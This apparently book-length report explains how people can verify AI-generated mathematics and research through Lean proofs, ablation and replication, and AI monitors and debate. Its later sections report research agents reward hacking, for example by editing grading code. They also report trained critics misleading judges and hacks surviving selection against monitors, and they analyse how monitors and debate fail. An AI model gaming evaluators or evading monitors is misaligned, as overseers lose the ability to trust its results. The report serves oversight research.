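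The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a quick mechanical test settle a claim. Searches can produce certificates for much harder problems. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that three researchers working with Anthropic's Claude announced matrices of twelve sizes that nobody had found before. The smallest has 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill such a grid, so no search could try them all. But a computer can check a finished grid in seconds by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, or about 149 million pairs of entries.

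A certificate may cover only part of what people want to know. For instance, one counterexample can certify that a conjecture is false. But showing that it always holds takes a proof, no matter how many cases have been confirmed, and that proof can be too long for anyone to read.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A very short theorem in Lean, the proof checker, looks like this:

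`theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement, that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b, comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof here just refers to a theorem in Lean's library. Lean checks a proof the same way whether it has one line or a million.

How much a person must check therefore depends on the length of the statement, not the length of the proof. On 20 November 2026, according to Liu, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He released it as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. At the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading the file would take 17 working years. Liu's account, from the same month, mentions no independent confirmation, but anyone who wants to confirm the proof can run the checker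 and then read a much smaller amount of text closely.

A person checking a Lean proof has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. They also have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which marks a step as accepted without proof.

The hardest part is deciding whether the formal statement means what people intended. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For example, with natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by 0. A theorem's assumptions can also accidentally contradict one another, and then any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. A good test is to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions, or to derive a simple case whose answer is already known.

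### How one symbol can make a problem easy

A mathematician might ask whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. They might have in mind the list 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. But in Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so a formal statement that allows any natural number as the exponent also includes 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, which adds three 1s to the list.

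With the 1s, the problem has a short solution. Suppose the list is sorted and the terms so far can produce every total from 0 to S. If the next term, M, is at most S + 1, including it produces every total up to S + M. So it is enough to show that the terms before M always add up to at least M − 1.

Let 3ᵃ be the first power of 3 not yet used. The earlier powers of 3 add up to (3ᵃ − 1)/2. Since M is the smallest unused term, 3ᵃ is at least M, so these powers contribute at least (M − 1)/2. By the same reasoning, the powers of 4 contribute at least (M − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 at least (M − 1)/6. Together they contribute at least:

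(M − 1) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = M − 1

Without the 1s, each of the three sums is smaller by 1, so the guaranteed total falls to M − 4 and the argument fails. The totals 5, 6 and 8 are then impossible, and showing that such gaps eventually stop takes much more work.

Lean would accept the short proof, because it correctly proves the statement as written. Nothing would keep a search from proving the easy version either. But a person could notice the mistake by working out one small case. The formal version allows 5 as a total, since 5 = 1 + 4, but the intended version doesn't.

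### A formal lemma that was easier than the written one

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Liu notes that the result allows an outside force on the fluid, so it doesn't settle the unforced version of the problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The formal proof, written in Lean, has about 230,000 lines. OpenAI also published a paper with the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

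*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the original paper with the Lean code and found that the code proves a weaker version of one of the paper's lemmas. Given a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, the lemma limits the size of the first m derivatives of a second function, whose slope in a fixed direction is F.

To recover the second function, the proof splits F into waves and divides each wave by a number that depends on its frequency k. This number can be as small as about 1/k, so the division can make a wave k times larger. Taking m derivatives multiplies the wave by another factor of kᵐ. On the other hand, the smoother F is, the faster its waves shrink as k grows. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. The waves in the answer then have a size of at most about:

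kᵐ × k / kᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/k³

The paper's version needs m + 4 derivatives of F because the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so their sizes add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which is finite. The closest Lean version requires m + 5 derivatives, which makes the waves shrink like 1/k⁴. The Lean version follows from the paper's version, but not the other way round.

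The theorem that Lean checked still holds, because the formal proof needed only the weaker lemma. But the check doesn't establish the paper's lemma, so a mathematician who used that lemma elsewhere would be relying on a result that nobody has formally verified. Bastounis and colleagues found a second place where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

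They also show that a formal proof can hide an error in a written one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model produced a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The claim was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

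Bastounis and colleagues explain why a formal proof can differ from the written one. The AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, whether by repairing a mistake or by substituting a new argument. Formalisation is therefore itself a search, in which Lean checks exactly whether the theorem is proved but nothing checks whether the formal proof follows the written one.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

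### Erdős problems marked "open"

A correct proof of the right statement may still not be new. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems across his papers, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the 1,105 problems on the list were marked open at the end of October 2025.

Around that time, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that he had missed.

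*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) examined 700 of the problems marked open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which reviews the study, an AI system screened the problems and human experts then evaluated the results for correctness and novelty. They counted 13 problems as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature. The other five, less than 1% of the 700, had "seemingly novel" solutions that the system had found by itself, though Liu puts the number of autonomous solutions at four.

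A filter like this saves experts a great deal of time, but it can still leave them reading mostly wrong proofs. Suppose an AI system attempts 700 problems and gets 20 right, and the filter passes 90% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. The experts receive 18 right proofs and 68 wrong ones, so almost four fifths of what they read is wrong. If the filter passed only 2% of the wrong proofs, they would receive about 14 wrong ones. Because the system produces far more wrong proofs than right ones, the most important way to improve the filter is to make it reject more of the wrong ones.

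After finding the 18 right proofs, the experts still have to ask whether each one answers the question Erdős meant and whether somebody has already published it. If the proofs were in Lean, the experts could skip the first round of reading, but they would still have to ask these questions. Liu describes several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 and that another AI system formalised in Lean. Some already had solutions, and one had been set in China's team selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

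The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but it can't detect whether the proof's ideas are properly credited. In August 2026, OpenAI announced advances on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting advances used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

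Only some of the work comes with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative who said that about half of the results were published without full verification. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

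The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions. It isn't clear who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

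Independent checking has covered only a small part of the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Liu writes that an AI checking tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

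These figures can't give an error rate for the whole release. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of it, but nobody has checked all the others. The eleven preprints weren't a random sample, because they all claimed progress on central problems. Liu also helped develop the tool that found the mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

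If 58% of the manuscripts have no formal proof and an expert needs 20 hours for each, reviewing them all would take about 8,400 hours, or a little over four working years. The sign error suggests starting with the manuscripts that others depend on. Checking one of these protects all the manuscripts that depend on it, while checking a dependent manuscript might not reveal a fault in the one it relies on.

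Reviewers also have to decide which results are worth their time. Some mathematicians suggested that the model had come up with certain questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or that ran against what experts believed. If so, nobody had an intended meaning to compare with the formal statement, and a person would have to judge whether the question was worth asking. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model succeeds in each field.

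### When there is only expert judgement

First Proof is a set of ten problems that eleven mathematicians took from their current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that the answers are complete arguments in specialised fields, so their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. The use of a majority suggests that even specialists may disagree about whether a proof is complete.

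A research project may not produce a proof that anyone could grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers about AI, and those papers' authors judged the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the papers.

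The authors were well placed to judge, since they had already spent a long time on the same questions. They may also have favoured their own approach, so it would be useful to have other specialists judge both the agents' work and the authors' without knowing which is which. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that a finished experiment with working code can still be poor research. A supervisor who checked only that the code ran would have missed the problem.

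### Finding a simpler program with the same score

People can also reduce how much they have to understand. If a simpler program does as well as the best one the search found, they can study the simpler one instead.

Pelleriti and colleagues offer evidence that simpler programs often exist. They took programs from the middle of mathematical searches and tuned only their numerical settings, using Bayesian optimisation. Each program had about six settings, and the tuning used 24 trials. It improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight the same and made six worse. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. In a problem about spreading out points so that no three form a small triangle, the full search reached 0.521, while a tuned earlier program reached 0.886.

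In runs like these, the later rounds mostly found better numerical values for an existing idea. An overseer could read the earlier program, tune it, and skip the later ones if the scores match. A lower score from the tuned program would suggest that the later changes deserve a closer look. The evidence covers only short runs on a few mathematical tasks, so longer searches might add more new structure.

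The same approach works for proofs, although people have to simplify them carefully and check the result as a new proof. Liu describes two mathematicians who used an AI system to find a common framework for two problems, then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude before publishing it.

### Removing parts to see what matters

Ablation means removing one part of a program at a time and scoring what is left. It shows which parts the score depends on, even if nobody understands how they work. These invented scores are for a packing program:

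| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2.63 |
| Without the numerical optimiser | 2.50 |
| Without the symmetrical first layout | 2.63 |
| Without the random restarts | 2.63 |
| Without the first layout or the restarts | 2.55 |

The optimiser clearly matters. Removing only the first layout or only the restarts seems to make no difference, but removing both lowers the score, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. Testing one part at a time would miss this. For a program with ten parts, removing each part separately takes ten tests, but testing every combination of removals takes 1,023.

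Ablation can also expose an exploit. If removing code that has no obvious connection to the problem makes the score drop sharply, somebody should read that code first. For example, removing the redefinition of "length" that one AlphaEvolve user described would show how much of the score came from it. But ablation uses the same evaluator as the search, so code that exploits a flaw in the evaluator will look valuable until a person examines it.

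### Running the search again

Replication can show whether a result was due to luck. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points where a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the original prompt ten times for each. Almost all of the resulting programs ran, though very few were identical to the original. The typical new program reached 76% of the original's score.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the improvements are broadly reproducible even though the programs aren't. That may be too generous, because a replay's percentage of the improved score doesn't show how much of the improvement it reproduced. If a search had improved a program from 0.95 to 1.00, a replay that scored 0.95 would reach 95% of the improved score without reproducing any of the gain. In one of their examples, the replays reached 96% of the improved score, but they describe the pattern as a return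 to the parent program. A better measure would be the share of the gain over the parent that each replay reproduces.

Replication guards only against luck. An exploit would pass it too, so people still need a separate check such as hidden tests.

### Tracing where the winner came from

A reviewer can usually read all of a winning program's ancestors, but the changes from one ancestor to the next can be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This share grew over the course of the search in 118 of 121 runs. A reviewer who compares each program only with its parent will therefore see many old lines marked as new. Comparing each program with all of its ancestors identifies these repeated lines, so the reviewer has less to read.

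A reviewer can also start with the kinds of change that tend to raise the score. The researchers had a language model label every change. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Compared with other changes, the odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high when a change added an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high when it altered the program's structure or made the program more efficient. The figure for outside libraries is the least certain, because it comes from only 104 changes and this was the only category where the model's labels did not agree well with human labels.

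Lineage is more informative when a system records exactly what each result depends on. Pharos, a system of cooperating agents that Liu describes, stores every intermediate result that passes its checks, along with the earlier results used to prove it. While searching for a new proof of a geometry theorem, it accumulated 273 such results, but the final proof used only four. A mathematician checking that proof can ignore the other 269, because a valid proof depends only on the steps it cites. The lineage of an evolved program shows where a line of code came from, but people have to run an experiment to find out whether the line still matters.

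## Can AI systems review the search on people's behalf?

Running ablations, repeating searches and reading a winner's ancestors all take expert time, and an organisation with hundreds of searches would need that time for each one. It could give some of the work to other AI systems. One option is a monitor, an AI model that reads the full record of a run (its trajectory) and passes suspicious cases to a person. Another is debate, in which two AI models dispute a claim until the person only has to judge one small step. In both cases the person sees only a small part of the search, and AI models determine which part.

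### Finding one bad command among hundreds

Li and colleagues, who ran the AutoBenchmark experiment, also built HackBench, which tests how well monitors find reward hacks. It contains 169 trajectories of research agents working on 13 machine learning tasks. The median trajectory has over a million characters and 264 commands, and a median of one command is part of a hack. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to read such a trajectory.

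In 41 of the trajectories, the agents cheated of their own accord. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks they came up with themselves covered only a few types, so the researchers inserted hacks into the other 128. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, add commands to a real trajectory and then change any later output that those commands would have affected. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the cases where the auditors disagreed.

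Many of the hacks look like ordinary work. For example, an agent might report its best saved model when the task requires the final one, or edit the grading code to keep the best of several runs instead of the average. A monitor has to know the rules of the task to see that anything is wrong.

Each monitor had to list the commands that made up the hack. Precision is the share of the listed commands that really belonged to it, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor listed. F1 combines the two:

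F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the hack is a single command, and a monitor lists it along with two innocent ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Listing all 264 commands would also give a recall of 1, but an F1 below 0.01. These are the results for five of the eight monitors, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
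| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

F1 can be lower than both other figures because Li and colleagues calculated it for each trajectory and then averaged the results. GLM-5.2 wrote the inserted hacks but came last at finding hacks, so a model that can write a hack isn't necessarily good at spotting one in a long record.

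Locating a hack is harder than flagging a run as suspicious. Flagging is a yes-or-no judgment, which a monitor can get right for the wrong reason, such as a harmless command that looks odd. Every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so a monitor that flagged everything would always be right. Picking one command at random from the median trajectory would have a 1 in 264 chance of locating the hack.

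Since HackBench has no honest runs, it can't show how often a monitor raises a false alarm. It may also be too easy. The researchers found its natural hacks by first having GPT-5.6 Sol screen many trajectories, so hacks that this model overlooks are probably missing.

### What false alarms cost

As with the filter for mathematical proofs, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs and flags 90% of those with a hack and 5% of those without one. A person who gets only a flag has to read the whole run, which takes 12 hours. If the monitor also points to the right command, checking takes ten minutes.

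| Runs with a hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Human time per hack found, flag only | Human time per hack found, with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 14 hours | 11 minutes |
| 3% | 27 | 49 | 34 hours | 28 minutes |
| 0.3% | 2.7 | 50 | 234 hours | 3.2 hours |

The top two rows are close to the rates that Huang and colleagues found for open-ended and narrow research tasks. In the bottom row, about 95% of the alarms are false. Catching every hack would lower the 234 hours only to 211, while halving the false alarms would lower them to 123.

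The last column assumes that the monitor points to the right place. If it flags a dishonest run but points to an innocent command, the person may check that command, find nothing wrong and clear the run, which can be as harmful as having no alarm.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on problems too hard for people to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a function from an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second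 replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The human judge then only has to check which version is installed.

How little a judge has to read can be calculated. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is supposedly wrong. Each step combines two inputs into one output. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most:

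log₂ s + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to give the location of the disputed step, and the other three bits are that step's two inputs and its output. For a computation of about a million steps, the total is 23 bits. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never overlook an error.

### What the 2023 theorems give the judge

Real models do overlook errors, and their computing power is limited. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that there are debate rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only as T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The result also covers cases where the AI system comes up with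 the solution itself and then argues for it.

That theorem treats human judgement as a fixed answer to each question, but another allows for disagreement between people. In the researchers' example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must leave out those with clear flaws. It predicts that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If its opponent disputes this, the judge asks a number of people and compares their answers with the prediction.

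The number of judgements then grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in individual judgements. If each judgement's probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K × ε. The number of judgements still doesn't depend on the argument's length, provided K doesn't, but it is large. The printed protocol draws 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples, which for K = 1 is about 20 million judgements on one disputed step. A version that the researchers verified in Lean uses different constants, so the exact figure means little, but the human work can still be far too much even if it doesn't grow with the argument's length.

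Both theorems assume that people could check the entire argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The researchers leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions. An argument that a training run followed its instructions might meet these conditions, but a claim that a research question is worth a year's work probably wouldn't, since people may not agree on what would count as checking it.

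### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051, the earlier example, is prime, when it is actually 83 × 97. The debater could divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can refute this by finding 83 and pointing to its range. If the number instead has hundreds of digits, a quick test still shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the opponent can't tell which one without finding a factor, which is impractical for a number that size.

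Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose on their own in earlier experiments. The 2023 rules avoid the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

Prover-estimator debate, the method from the 2025 paper, turns the opponent into an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it again. A person judges the small claim at the end. The prover earns points for identifying the estimator's errors, and more points for larger errors.

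Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks is most likely true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw, even if the estimator never finds it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can guarantee itself a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does. An estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover who is usually wrong below that minimum. If training brings both sides to their best strategies, the prover's answers are correct with a probability close to 1.

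A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in individual claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. The rules reject a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to split it up, so some true results would fail.

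The theorem is again of limited use in practice. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone is worth up to 1, so training would have to pick up a very faint signal. The bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten.

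An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

Some researchers look for alternatives to a contest between two models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops rules for checking a single AI system. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

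### Does debate help real judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a short exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, but didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

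Debate clearly improved on people's first answers, many of which were wrong, but 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% they could have scored by guessing. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, with about 100 in each, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

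When AI models were the judges, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five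 pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest running a simple test before using a critic, to find out whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments used debaters that nobody had trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained at the same time, accuracy held up, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

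But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to some form of judge hacking by default. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic did learn to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

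### When the searcher is much stronger than the overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player D points behind wins with probability:

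1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player 400 Elo points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers would do better, where each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds.

Suppose an overseer facing the strongest system directly would be 300 points behind in the game and succeed 15% of the time. Suppose also that the gap in general ability is 500 points and that general ability translates fully into skill at the game. Each model added between them makes every contest easier but adds another chance to fail. With one model, each overseer is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. With two, each overseer is slightly ahead and succeeds 55% of the time, but all three steps succeed only 16% of the time.

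With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in finding a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding a backdoor (a hidden malicious function) in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system. All four rates fell when the overseen system was stronger.

The game with backdoors is the closest to reviewing the programs from a search. In that game, ability helped attackers more than it helped overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. The experiments used 2025 models and fairly simple backdoors, and debate did well partly because the setup assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate to deceive the judge. A real search differs from these games, so the percentages are best read as a comparison between kinds of oversight.

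### AI reviews of research papers

When a search produces a research paper, an AI reviewer has to judge an argument. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better.

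King and Worthington compared AI and human reviews in a paper that has not been peer reviewed. Times Higher Education reports that the AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers.

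Musgrave, an academic who discussed the paper in his newsletter, thinks its claims are too strong for such a limited sample. He objects that the judges compared the reviews without having the papers, so they may have rewarded form over substance. He also says a good human reviewer picks out the few points that matter most, while the judges scored reviews against a list of criteria. Several of his points come from a review of the paper he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write, which he found useful but no substitute for human judgement.

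King and Worthington anticipated part of this criticism. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style decided the outcome, and they checked the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

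The larger problem for oversight is that the study measured which review people and models preferred, not how many serious faults a reviewer would catch or whether the papers improved. The people who wrote these drafts also had no reason to write for an AI reviewer. A search that depends on an AI reviewer's approval would keep whatever the reviewer approves, including work that only looks sound, and a high average quality of review wouldn't prevent this. In July 2026, Ananya reported in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools are fairly easy to mislead.

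### Blind spots that the searcher and the reviewer share

Adding more monitors seems an obvious remedy but, as with the developer who compared two agents' answers, it works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of all hacks. If their errors are independent, three monitors together miss 2.7%. Now suppose instead that 20% of hacks are of a kind that no model recognises, and that each monitor independently misses one in eight of the rest. A single monitor still misses 30%, but more monitors barely help:

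| Monitors | Hacks missed by all, independent errors | Hacks missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Several findings suggest that real models are closer to the last column than one would like. Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate after a debate, even with more judges, while weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels of similar AI judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse panels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which draws on reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR, finds that AI reviewers offer a narrower range of perspectives than human reviewers.

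Using a different company's model as the reviewer probably helps. King and Worthington did this, but note evidence that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models. In debate, the two sides are often copies of one model, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. If that model can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, neither debater will raise it, and the judge won't hear about it.

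Selection can also create a new blind spot. When a search discards every candidate that a monitor flags, as Vesper does when it chooses parents, the surviving hacks are the ones the monitor misses. Their descendants are likely to share the features that got them past it. A monitor that caught 90% of hacks in testing may therefore catch far fewer late in the run. Similarly, Li and colleagues mention that monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can catch reward hacking but become unreliable when training optimises against them. It is safer to keep at least one monitor whose verdicts the search never uses.

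### Checking the reviewer

People can find out what share of a monitor's alarms are real with fairly little effort by checking them. To learn what the monitor misses, they have to read runs that it cleared. In the earlier example, 3% of runs contain a hack and the monitor catches 90% of those hacks. About 0.3% of the runs it clears therefore contain a hack, so a random sample of 300 cleared runs would contain about one on average, and none 38% of the time. If the monitor caught nothing, the same sample would contain nine or ten. People can therefore use a sample of this size to identify a useless monitor, but not to distinguish a good one from an excellent one. At 12 hours a run, one person would need nearly two working years to read the sample.

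People can test a monitor by planting hacks for it to find, just as they can test a human supervisor with planted faults. This takes much less work than reading cleared runs, because people already know where the hacks are. If a monitor finds 36 of 40 planted hacks, its true catch rate for hacks of that kind is probably between 76% and 97%. People learn little from the test about kinds of hack that nobody thought to plant. If another AI model wrote the planted hacks, the missing kinds are likely to include some that both the model and the monitor overlook.

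The person doing the spot check makes mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 5% and 10%, a false claim could pass up to 14.5% of checks. Adding a second person would reduce this rate only if they didn't make the same mistake.

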